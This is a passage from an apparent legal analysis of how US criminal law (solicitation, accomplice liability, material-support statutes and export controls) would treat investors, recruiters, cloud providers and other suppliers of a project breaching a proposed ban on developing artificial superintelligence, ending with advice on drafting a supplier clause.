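A person who solicits a crime must want it to happen, but may attach conditions. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose is still a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. An investor who tells a founder to go ahead with a banned training run if the first tests look good is therefore soliciting a crime. The exception would cover her if she told him to go ahead only if the regulator confirmed that the run was lawful.

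In *People v. Lubow* (1971), two jewellers suggested that a diamond dealer buy stones on credit, never pay for them and go bankrupt. The dealer did not do so, but New York's highest court upheld their convictions because making the suggestion was itself the offence. Someone who regrets soliciting a crime has a defence under the Code only if he persuades the other person not to commit it or otherwise prevents it. A recruiter therefore has no such defence if he merely withdraws his offer after the researcher has started work.

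If the crime is committed, the solicitor becomes an accomplice and the solicitation merges into that crime, so the Code does not allow a court to convict him of both. A court also could not convict the recruiter of six solicitations for approaching six people about one training run, because section 5.05(3) permits only one conviction for attempts, solicitations and conspiracies aimed at the same crime.

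Penalties for solicitation vary widely. The Model Penal Code generally grades solicitation the same as the crime solicited, but it grades solicitation of the most serious felonies one level lower. New York's statute covers a person who, intending that someone else commit a crime, "solicits, requests, commands, importunes or otherwise attempts to cause" them to do it. If the state made ASI development a class B felony, soliciting it would be a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year in jail. Texas punishes solicitation only of capital and first-degree felonies, according to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning. A Texas ban with a 20-year maximum would normally create a second-degree felony, so the state's general solicitation statute would not cover it.

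### The gap in federal law

Congress created a federal solicitation offence in 1984 because it considered a person who makes a serious effort to induce a violent crime "a clearly dangerous person", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of Solicitation*. The offence, in section 373 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies only to felonies that have the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. The circumstances must also strongly corroborate the defendant's intent.

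Developing a banned model involves no force, so section 373 would probably not cover a request to train one. Although the American bill's definition includes systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone used or threatened force. In *United States v. Taylor* (2022), the Supreme Court applied a definition worded much like section 373 and considered only what prosecutors must prove, however violent the defendant's own conduct had been.

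The gap matters mainly when the other person refuses. If he agrees and builds the system, section 2 of Title 18 makes the person who solicited him an accomplice. If he agrees and the project then collapses, both can face a conspiracy charge, which carries up to five years in prison under the general statute. Neither charge covers the recruiter's approaches to the two researchers who said no.

A prosecutor could try to charge a refused request as an attempt, if the ban punished attempts. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, phoned the president of Braniff, who taped the call, and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20 per cent. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could amount to attempted monopolisation even though Braniff had not agreed. But Crandall would have committed the proposed crime himself, jointly with Braniff. A recruiter who asks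 a researcher to train a model is less directly involved in the crime, and courts have disagreed about whether a request alone is an attempt.

Congress could close the gap by naming solicitation in the ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* mentions people who attempt "to violate or circumvent" the ban but not people who ask others to do so. This omission is common. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a bill against AI trade with China, punishes attempt, conspiracy and aiding but not solicitation.

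A drafter could copy section 373 and drop the requirement of force. Its maximum prison term is half that of the crime solicited, so soliciting a breach of a 20-year ban would carry up to ten years. The drafter should probably keep the corroboration requirement, which protects people who only talk. It would protect funders much less, because the Senate committee behind section 373 listed an offer of payment as an example of a corroborating circumstance.

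### People who pay

A payment can be solicitation of a crime, assistance with it, or neither, depending mostly on what the payer bought. In the table, the payer knows that the developer is breaking the law.

| Who pays | Is the payment a request? | Does it assist the crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Investor buying general shares | No | Not if she buys from another shareholder; possibly if the company issues new shares |
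| Investor funding a named training run | Often, if her words or terms show what the money is for | Yes |
| Lender with a data centre as security | Rarely, unless the loan terms require the run | Yes, if the money pays for the project |
| Customer commissioning the system | Yes | Yes, if it pays before the system is finished |
| Government sponsor | Yes, if an official orders the system | Yes, but the agency itself may be immune |

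Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. If she buys new shares, the company can spend her money on a banned run, but she has not asked it to do anything specific. By contrast, a shareholder who proposes a resolution telling the company to train the banned system has made a request, however few shares she owns. If an investor with a board seat votes for the run, a prosecutor may not need solicitation, because section 2.07(6) of the Code holds a person responsible for conduct he causes in a company's name as if he had acted in his own.

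An investor who funds a specific banned training run has assisted it as soon as the developer spends the money. It is harder to say whether she also solicited it, since the founder usually approaches her. If he shows her a plan for a banned run and she responds by wiring $50 million, her payment surely encourages him. The founder is already guilty of solicitation when he asks her for the money, because he is asking her to become an accomplice. If she declines, she has committed no crime and can testify against him.

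The investor in the invented case told the founder that she wanted him "past human level" before anyone else. This is a request if it is read as a message to a company planning an illegal run. But the company claimed to make drug discovery software, and she could say that she meant past human level at finding drugs. That would be lawful, because a system that is better than people only at finding drugs is not ASI, which has to exceed people in most domains. The prosecutor would look for earlier messages in which the founder had told her more about the company's plans.

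The Code also makes it hard to convict a venture capital fund, because most are limited partnerships. Under section 2.07(3), an unincorporated association is guilty of an offence only if a statute outside the Code expressly makes it liable or if it neglects a duty the law imposes on it. Solicitation is an offence within the Code, so the fund could not be convicted unless the legislature wrote partnerships into the ban. The partner who sent the message could still go to prison.

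A lender whose loan is secured on a data centre can recover its money even if the model is useless, as long as somebody will buy the building and the chips. It has little reason to want the crime to succeed, so it should usually be safe under a purpose test. That could change if the loan terms tie its money to the crime. An ordinary loan requires the borrower to obey the law, but some lenders might release each instalment only after the developer reaches a stage of the banned run. Instalments also give the lender repeated chances to stop. If it learns of the crime and still releases the next $20 million, that is a new act of funding, whereas a shareholder who learns of the crime after paying for her shares has no further payment to withhold.

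Lenders have a separate reason to check. Tom's Guide reported that the US bill would let the government seize assets associated with a violation. If Congress used its ordinary forfeiture procedures, a lender with no reason to suspect the project could generally protect its claim on the data centre. A lender that knew about the violation could lose that claim even if it was never charged with a crime.

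The customer who commissions a system comes closest to the person who hires a burglar. The contract sets out what the developer must build, and payment on delivery shows that the customer wants the work to succeed. Contracts that specify a job but leave the method to the developer are more difficult. A hospital group that orders software to run its wards has not solicited ASI development if a lawful system could do the work, even if the developer decides to build something illegal. Subscribers to the developer's chatbot may contribute to its costs, but they are asking only for access to the chatbot.

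A government sponsor raises problems that private payers do not. The Code's definition of a corporation excludes bodies that a government agency sets up to carry out a government programme, so a government laboratory could not be guilty under its rules on corporate liability. An official who ordered the banned system could be guilty, but a federal official charged by a state would claim immunity for acts that federal law authorised. Foreign governments have less protection when they act through companies. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the federal statute on foreign sovereign immunity did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal charges, and the next year an appeals court rejected its remaining claim to immunity.

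The developer might also argue that it relied on the sponsor's assurance that the project was legal. Section 2.04(3) of the Code gives a defence to someone who reasonably relies on an official interpretation of the law, but only if it comes from the body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing that law. A general's assurance would not be enough if a department of AI enforced the ban.

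### Recruiters and the people they hire

Hiring someone to commit a crime is a traditional form of solicitation, and both *General Principles* and Lumen Learning list "hire" among the words typical of it. A signing bonus is therefore good evidence against a recruiter who knows what the job is, though a prosecutor does not need one. A recruitment agency that believes it is filling posts in drug discovery has no criminal purpose, however large the bonuses.

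A recruiter who lies to a candidate about the job may not be guilty of solicitation. If he tells an engineer that she will be modelling proteins, he has not asked her to commit a crime, because she would lack the required knowledge. But under section 2.06(2) of the Code, a person who has the state of mind for an offence and causes an innocent person to carry it out is guilty of it himself. If the engineer never starts work, the prosecutor could charge the recruiter with attempt.

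Laboratories often hire whole teams from one another. Suppose a company running a banned project persuades a team leader at a lawful laboratory to join it and bring seven colleagues. The company's recruiter has solicited the leader and has also asked her to solicit the other seven. She commits the same offence when she starts asking them to join. If a lawful laboratory instead recruits a team from a banned project, its recruiter is encouraging the team to stop committing a crime. He would be guilty only if he wanted them to continue the illegal work at the new laboratory.

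An engineer who accepts an offer from a banned project can be guilty of conspiracy before she starts work. For the most serious felonies, the Code requires no further act, and resigning a week later does not undo the offence unless she also thwarts the plan. Once she begins training the model, she is a principal, because she is doing what the ban forbids. Fear of dismissal is no defence, since duress under the Code requires a threat of unlawful force.

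An engineer's status as a principal matters most if she is indifferent and only wants her salary. A purpose test protects an indifferent supplier, but if the ban forbids *knowingly* developing ASI, knowledge is enough to convict the engineer. A prosecutor would therefore try to describe as many people as possible as developers. In the invented case, the prosecutor might argue that the contractor's graders were helping to train the model and that the contractor, who assigned the work, was developing it. The contractor's lawyer would reply that grading answers is a service to the developer. If the ban does not define "develop", the judge and jury would have to decide.

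Staff in finance, catering or personnel are plainly not developing anything, so a prosecutor would have to charge them as accomplices.

### Crimes that need two sides

Some crimes require a second person, and legislatures often mean to punish only one of the two. A bar cannot illegally sell beer to a sixteen-year-old, for example, unless a sixteen-year-old buys it. Under section 2.06(6)(b) of the Model Penal Code, a person is not an accomplice if the offence "is so defined that his conduct is inevitably incident to its commission". Section 5.04(2) extends this protection to solicitation and conspiracy, so a prosecutor cannot charge the buyer with solicitation for asking for the beer. New York has a similar exemption.

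The exception for conduct inevitably incident to a crime should not protect a cloud provider that supplies chips to a banned project, though the provider might argue that nobody can develop superintelligence without them. The exception depends on how the legislature defined the offence. An offence of developing superintelligence requires only a developer, and a rich founder could in principle use his own chips and money. For the same reason, the exception would not protect investors, recruiters or customers who commission a system.

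The exception would matter more if the ban had separate offences for dealing in finished systems or providing money. Because distribution needs a recipient, a company that bought a finished system would not be guilty of soliciting the sale if the ban punished distribution but not acquisition. It would still be guilty of soliciting development if it had asked the developer to build the system. According to Tom's Guide, the American bill apparently covers acquisition too, so the buyer would be a principal and the exception would not help. Similarly, a founder who accepts an investor's money would have a defence to a charge of helping the investor commit a funding offence, but not to a charge of using the money to develop the system.

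### Advocacy and job advertisements

Solicitation usually consists of words, so defendants in the United States will often invoke the First Amendment. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke at an Ohio rally about possible "revengeance" against the government, and the state convicted him under a law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In England, the Serious Crime Act's offences of encouraging crime cover much of the same conduct without an equivalent constitutional limit.

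Under that test, someone could write a newspaper column saying that the ban is foolish and that every laboratory should defy it. A large training run takes weeks to prepare, so the column is very unlikely to cause an imminent one.

A recruiter cannot use the same argument to defend a job offer just because the job starts next month. Michael Williams offered images of child sexual abuse in an internet chat room and later challenged a federal law against promoting such material. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. It distinguished such proposals from abstract advocacy of illegality. A message offering a particular researcher $2 million to work on a banned run is such a proposal.

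*United States v. Hansen* (2023) is the most useful case for anyone drafting a ban. Helaman Hansen cheated hundreds of migrants by falsely telling them that they could become citizens if American adults adopted them. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing a non-citizen to enter or live in the country illegally. Hansen argued that the law, read literally, would also criminalize merely giving a migrant friendly advice to stay. The Supreme Court avoided this problem by reading "encourages or induces" in its criminal-law sense, as solicitation and facilitation, so the law requires a purpose to bring about a specific illegal act.

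Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. She pointed out that Congress had removed the words "assist" and "solicit" from an earlier version of the statute. She argued that the majority had rewritten the law, and that ordinary people, reading it as written, would still be afraid to speak. Her criticism is a good reason for legislators to write "with the purpose that the offence be committed" into an ASI ban. If they instead made it a crime to "encourage" superintelligence, courts would probably still require purpose, but only after some researchers and journalists had decided to keep quiet.

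Public job advertisements fall between a published column and a private offer. The Supreme Court remarked in *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) that a government could forbid a newspaper to publish a want ad proposing a sale of narcotics. The same would apply to an advertisement for engineers to "help us train a superintelligence in breach of the federal ban." The advertiser does not need to have a particular reader in mind, because solicitation does not require a request to a specific person. A federal appeals court held this in 2012 when it reinstated the section 373 conviction of William White, a neo-Nazi who had posted a juror's home address on his website.

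Real advertisements would seldom openly describe a banned project. Companies already use "superintelligence" as a brand, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. An advertisement that invites people to "build superintelligence" might therefore refer to ordinary models, safety research, or work in a country with no ban. A prosecutor would need to prove what the job actually was and what the person who placed the advertisement wanted the new staff to do.

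Prosecutors may still use a defendant's protected speech as evidence of motive or intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). The recruiter in the invented case thought the world needed superintelligence. If he had written an article saying so, publishing it would not have been a crime, but the prosecutor could read it to the jury to show why he made the six calls.

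## Using offences that punish the supply itself

To convict a supplier as an accomplice, a prosecutor has to connect the supplier to somebody else's crime and, in many courts, prove that the supplier wanted that crime to succeed. A legislature can remove both requirements by making the supply itself a crime. Congress has done this for support to terrorists, help with weapons of mass destruction and exports of sensitive goods. None of these laws was written for a superintelligence project, so any application to one is an analogy, but they show how a supplier offence can be defined and what evidence it takes to convict.

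### Material support for terrorism

Section 2339A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1994, makes it a crime to provide material support "knowing or intending" that it will be used to prepare for or carry out any of a long list of violent crimes. Material support means any property or service except medicine and religious materials, so it includes money, lodging, training, communications equipment and staff. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies.

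Because knowing is enough, a seller who is certain of the buyer's plan is guilty even if he would prefer it to fail. Helping with the preparations is also enough, so he can be guilty even if the attack never happens. But the prosecutor still has to prove that the seller knew about a planned crime, and a careful buyer will not tell the seller about it.

Congress dealt with that problem two years later. Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, makes it a crime to knowingly support a group on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. The defendant must know either that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism, but need not know what it will do with the help. The maximum prison sentence was 10 years until 2001 and is now 20, or life if a death results.

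Congress justified the offence in the Act that created it, finding that foreign terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit crimes. The Congressional Research Service traces this idea to a House committee report on the fungibility of money and other support. If a donor pays for a group's clinic, the group can spend what it saves on explosives.

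The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human rights group wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish organisation on the list, to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. It argued that it could be guilty only if it intended to further the PKK's terrorism. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that Congress had plainly chosen to require only knowledge of the group's connection to terrorism. He added that even peaceful help can free up a group's resources and make it look respectable. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, would have protected people who only taught and advised, unless they knew or intended that their help would further terrorist acts.

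Roberts also said that the Court was not suggesting Congress could extend the same prohibition to domestic organisations. An offence of supporting a listed American AI laboratory would raise the question of whether it could, especially if prosecutors used the offence against an academic who gave the laboratory advice. A cloud provider would have a weaker constitutional argument, since renting out chips is not speech.

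The list also shortens the trial. A group can challenge its designation in a federal appeals court, but someone charged with supporting it cannot argue at trial that the designation was a mistake. If a superintelligence ban worked this way, a prosecutor could convict a supplier without proving that the developer's system met the definition of ASI, which would remove the supplier's best protection under accomplice law.

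Section 2339B would also cover several people in the invented case. "Personnel" counts as material support, and attempting to provide it is a crime, so if the project had been on such a list, the recruiter could have been guilty for approaching the two researchers who refused. A separate offence, section 2339C, covers anyone who wilfully provides funds knowing they are to be used for terrorism, even if nobody uses them that way, so an investor could not defend herself by showing that the founder had spent her $50 million on something harmless.

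Banks also have a duty to keep any money they discover belongs to a listed group and report it to the Treasury, or face a civil penalty of $50,000 or twice the amount, whichever is greater. A similar duty would require a cloud provider that learns of a customer's crime to freeze the saved copies of the model and notify the government. Nobody would then need to argue about whether leaving the machines running was an act or an omission.

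### Lafarge

The best-known corporate conviction under these laws is that of Lafarge, a French cement company that kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. From August 2013 to October 2014 it paid about $5.9 million through middlemen to Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, which the United States treated as terrorist organisations. Some payments were fixed monthly sums, and others rose with the amount of cement the factory sold.

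In October 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in a federal court in Brooklyn to conspiring to provide material support. They agreed to pay about $778 million, roughly eleven times the subsidiary's sales revenue during the conspiracy. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at Lafarge wanted Islamic State to kill people. Under *Peoni*, the executives' lawyers could have made a strong defence argument that their clients only wanted to sell cement.

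A Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism in April 2026. It fined the company €1.125 million and sentenced Bruno Lafont, its former chief executive, to six years in prison. French law capped the fine, which was tiny compared with the American one, so the prison sentence was more likely to worry other executives.

French judges have also been investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, which is ordinary accomplice liability. In 2021 France's highest court ruled that a company can be an accomplice if it knowingly pays several million dollars to an organisation whose purpose is exclusively criminal, even if it pays only to keep trading. So a French prosecutor might not need a special supply offence to convict an indifferent supplier. This reasoning would apply more easily to suppliers of a company set up solely to build a banned system than to suppliers of a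 large AI laboratory with many lawful products.

### Weapons programmes

Section 832 of Title 18 applies the idea of material support to weapons. It sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who "willfully participates in or knowingly provides material support" to a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" (U.S. Code, 2022). That term covers organisations on the State Department's list and countries the department has designated as sponsors of terrorism. The department has designated Iran and North Korea but not Pakistan, so prosecutors would need other charges against someone who helped Pakistan build a bomb.

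A supplier can be guilty under section 832 even if the weapons programme fails, because the section defines such a programme as "a program or plan" for developing, acquiring or producing a weapon. The same definition in an ASI ban would let a prosecutor charge the contractor in the invented case even if 90 days of training had produced a useless model.

Congress passed section 832 in December 2004, in the same Act that added a sentence to section 2339B on what a defendant must know about the organisation. Section 832 has no such sentence, so a defendant who helped a weapons programme could face trial even if he did not know that its owner was on a list. His lawyer would cite *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), in which the Supreme Court required proof that a man charged with illegally possessing a gun knew he belonged to a category of people barred from having one. Courts would probably read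 a similar requirement into section 832, but a drafter who copied the section would leave them to settle the point.

Laws on biological and chemical weapons punish assistance without listing forbidden customers. Section 175 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), sets a maximum sentence of life for anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". Prosecutors must prove that the supplier knew it was helping with a weapon, which is usually difficult because laboratories buy the same equipment to make vaccines.

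Congress also created offences that are easier to prove than the main one. Under current U.S. law, possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to 10 years in prison. The prosecutor can prove this from the amount held and need not show what the owner meant to do with it. An equivalent offence for chips would have covered the developer who ordered 400 of them for "accounting", although it would punish the buyer rather than the seller.

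Laboratories must register with the government before they can hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. Under Section 175b, anyone who transfers a select agent to a person they know or have "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered faces up to five years in prison. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a much lower standard than knowledge, and a supplier who never looked at the customer's paperwork could be guilty under it. The low standard is easier to accept here because asking for proof of registration takes almost no effort, and the maximum sentence is a quarter of the one for supporting terrorists.

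The U.S. chemical weapons law, 18 U.S.C. § 229, has the widest wording. The section makes it a crime knowingly "to assist or induce, in any way, any person" to develop, produce, acquire or use a chemical weapon. The maximum sentence is any term of years in prison, but if the defendant's action kills someone, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. A seller in van Anraat's position would be guilty on the facts the Dutch courts found, because he knew what his customer was making.

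Courts can read a broadly worded offence more narrowly than its text, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014). After Carol Anne Bond discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, but the Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe that Congress had meant a law implementing an arms treaty to cover a local assault. If Congress made it a crime to assist ASI development "in any way", judges might similarly excuse a caterer who knew what the engineers were building, even though the wording would cover the caterer's work.

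### Export control

Export control is the existing law that comes closest to covering the supply of AI projects, because it already restricts who may buy the most powerful chips. But an American company normally needs no export licence to sell chips to an American developer who keeps them in the United States, so this law would not apply to the invented case.

Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers penalties for export control violations, forbids an unusually long list of supporting roles. Nobody may aid, solicit, or even "permit, or approve" a violation, so the section avoids the gap in the general federal law on solicitation. It also forbids selling, storing, lending, transporting, financing or servicing goods subject to the export rules while knowing that a violation involving them has occurred or is about to occur. A lender or a repair firm can break this rule without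 wanting the chips to reach China.

The criminal penalties are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but they apply only to people who act "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court explained that a wilful offender must know that his conduct is unlawful, though not which law he is breaking. A clerk who knew that chips were going to China but had never heard of any restriction would therefore not be guilty. The government could still seek a civil penalty from his employer of $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, generally without having to prove that the company knew about the violation. After a conviction, the government can also take property used in the crime and bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years.

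Most of the detail is in regulations from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Section 744.6 of these regulations bars Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence activities without a licence, even if no American product is involved. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the activity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* limits the section's general prohibitions to cases where no other part of the rules already requires a licence.

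The Bureau of Industry and Security has widened this rule. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended it to military-intelligence work. In October 2022 the Bureau added support for advanced chipmaking in China, and American engineers at Chinese chip companies had to stop work or get a licence. The Bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to foreign military users, military production and intelligence services. A superintelligence ban with a similar clause could cover recruiters and contractors who supply labour but no hardware.

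Section 744.23, which also dates from October 2022, concerns the buyer's use of the goods. Among other things, it requires a seller to get a licence if the seller knows that certain items will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that provides at least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, and the precision is the number of digits the machine carries in each operation.) Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 670 single-precision petaflops, so a supplier can tell from the chips' specifications and a floor plan whether a data centre of that size would qualify.

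The Bureau can also tell a company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022, before it published general rules on the same chips. After such a letter, the company cannot claim it did not know of the requirement.

In May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance that a company might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knew that the data centre would use them to train an AI model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with the training could need one too. The guidance only explained how the Bureau read its existing rules, so it created no new offence. A cloud company would also rarely have known how its customer meant to use the finished model.

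The Bureau published a list of warning signs at the same time. One was a data centre that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. A supplier that noticed such a sign and shipped anyway would have trouble proving its innocence, because the Bureau's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

The rules have changed a good deal since. On the day it issued the guidance, the Bureau announced it would rescind a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which would have required licences for advanced chips in much of the world and for the weights of some models trained on more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026 it began considering licences for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Its new rule on remote access depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power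 it rents, which are much easier to find out than a customer's military plans. Congress has been slower, and the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on exports of advanced technology to high-risk countries, went to the Banking Committee in April 2026.

### Hawley's bill

In January 2025 U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Congress has not passed it, but drafters can learn from its wording because it is an attempt to make nearly every form of supply to China's AI industry an offence.

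The bill would prohibit exports to China of any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI, including graphics processors and cloud services. It would also prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Anyone who "aids and abets" a violation would face the penalties in section 4819, including up to 20 years in prison. A second part would bar Americans from conducting AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, or aiding and abetting it. Violations would carry fines of up to $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals, but no prison term. A third part would bar Americans from knowingly lending to or holding shares in certain Chinese companies that do AI research and support China's military strategy, surveillance or human rights abuses.

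The trade ban and section 4819 both cover a person who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation, "or aids and abets" one. Because neither repeats "willfully" before "aids and abets", a prosecutor could argue that helpers can be convicted with a less guilty state of mind than principals. That argument would probably fail, since courts have long understood aiding and abetting to require intent. If it fails, Hawley's aiding clause adds little to section 2 of Title 18.

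A supplier can more easily know that it is breaking Hawley's rules than that it is helping to build superintelligence, because it can look up a company's headquarters in a public register. But the bill's definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". That would cover a spreadsheet, so an exporter would have little idea which of its products were forbidden.

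### Prosecutions for diverting Nvidia chips

Prosecutors have used the export laws against chip suppliers several times since 2025. The table gives four cases.

| Case | Defendants | What they allegedly shipped or tried to ship | Main charges | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, of ALX Solutions | Chips including Nvidia's H100, worth tens of millions of dollars | Violating the export-control statute | Arrested on a criminal complaint |
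| Tampa, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen | 400 Nvidia A100s; H100 and H200 orders that agents stopped | Conspiracy, export violations, smuggling, money laundering | Indicted |
| Houston, December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global; Benlin Yuan; Fanyue Gong | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Smuggling and export violations | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged the other two |
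| New York, March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others | Servers with Nvidia chips, at least $510 million of them in a few weeks of 2025 | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggling | Indicted |

If their allegations are right, these prosecutors had plenty of evidence of guilty intent. The Tampa group used a company called Janford Realtor that never sold any property. In the Houston case, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". In New York, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for inspectors to count while the real ones were in China. People who thought their sales were lawful would not have gone to this trouble, so the government could prove that they acted wilfully without examining their views on China's AI industry.

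Raymond, in the Tampa case, most resembles the chip reseller in the invented case. He ran an Alabama company that sold chips to Ho, and the group shipped 400 of them to China, the same number the reseller supplied. According to the indictment, he was part of the scheme. None of these cases involves anyone like the clerk who filled an online order without thinking about it, or a manufacturer that ignored its suspicions about its dealers. Prosecutors did not charge Nvidia in any of them.

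Prosecutors went further against Cadence, a Californian company that makes chip-design software. In 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on a blacklist, the Entity List, because the government believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. A few months after the listing, the subsidiary's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of the sales.

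The Houston case raised a different difficulty. Prosecutors announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. This gave the defendants no defence, since they had never applied for a licence. But a jury may wonder how dangerous a shipment can be if the government is about to approve similar ones. A defence lawyer in an ASI case would raise the same doubt if the regulator had just approved a larger training run at another company.

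### Lists, licences and named uses

Each of these laws asks a supplier to know something, and they differ mostly in how easily a prosecutor can prove that it did.

| Offence | What the supplier must know | Best evidence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | That the support is for a listed violent crime | What the buyer told it | 15 years; life if someone dies |
| Section 2339B | That the group is on the list or engages in terrorism | The published list | 20 years; life if someone dies |
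| Section 832 | That it is supporting the weapons programme; probably also whose it is | The published lists | 20 years |
| Section 175 | That it is assisting with a biological weapon | Messages, equipment, quantities | Life |
| Section 175b (transfers) | That the buyer is unregistered, or facts that should make it think so | The register | 5 years |
| Section 229 | That it is assisting with a chemical weapon | Messages, quantities | Any term of years; death or life if someone dies |
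| Section 4819 | That its conduct is unlawful | Licence rules, false labels, letters from the Bureau | 20 years |

A published list would work best against a project that operates abroad or openly defies a ban. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List, saying that the company's research was helping China modernise its military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no basis in fact. If the government listed a superintelligence project in the same way, every cloud company would know to refuse it, and a supplier's lawyer could hardly dispute what the client believed.

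The developer in the invented case would not have been on any list, because it pretended to be a drug company and officials discovered the project too late. A list also gives officials a lot of power. They could add a laboratory because they disliked its owners, and its suppliers would leave long before a court heard the appeal. Terrorist groups have few defenders when they are listed, but an AI laboratory may have thousands of employees and millions of lawful customers.

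A licence requirement is more promising against a secret project, because the supplier can ask to see the licence. If Congress combined the American bill's charter for advanced AI with a rule like section 175b, a cloud provider would have to check that any customer training above the threshold had a charter. The provider in the invented case could calculate before the run began that the run would exceed the bill's threshold. A customer who claimed to be running simulations would have had to explain why it needed no charter, and the sales director's order to stop looking would have been close to an admission of guilt.

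The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the provider knew the size of the run and had reason to believe the customer had no charter. She would not need to show that anyone expected the model to be superintelligent. If the rule extended to funding, the investor would be in a similar position, since she could have asked to see the charter before wiring the money. The contractor would know less, because 60 people grading answers cannot tell how many operations it took to train the model, though she could also ask to see the charter.

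Developers would look for ways around the threshold. If one rented 1,000 chips from each of ten companies, each company would see only about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the limit. Export law punishes anyone who acts with intent to evade the rules, which would cover a provider that suggested the split but not one that received an ordinary order for 1,000 chips. A developer might also find a more efficient way to train, and build something dangerous with a run that needed no charter. The provider's records would then show no violation, and the prosecutor would again have to rely on evidence such as the founder's emails to prove that the provider knew about the project.

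A named end use is the weakest of the three for ASI. The supercomputer rule works because the Bureau could state the forbidden use in petaflops and cubic feet. An offence of supplying chips "for use in developing superintelligence" would have no such measurement, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the supplier knew about a system that nobody had yet finished. She could prove that against the contractor, whom the head of training told about the ban, and against the recruiter, who told the researchers about it himself, but she could already convict both in many courts.

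## Writing a supplier clause into a ban

Legislators drafting a superintelligence ban can rely on general criminal law to cover suppliers or write a specific clause for them. A clause has to specify which suppliers it covers and what they must know to be liable. It should also set out how a supplier who has second thoughts can stop helping without going to prison.

### Whether to add an offence at all

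The simplest option is to leave out a supplier clause, because Section 2 of Title 18 would apply to a federal ban automatically and judges already know how to use it. But a supplier who knew about the crime and did not care would then go free in some courts and face 20 years in others. To change only that, a drafter could add one sentence saying whether knowledge is enough to convict.

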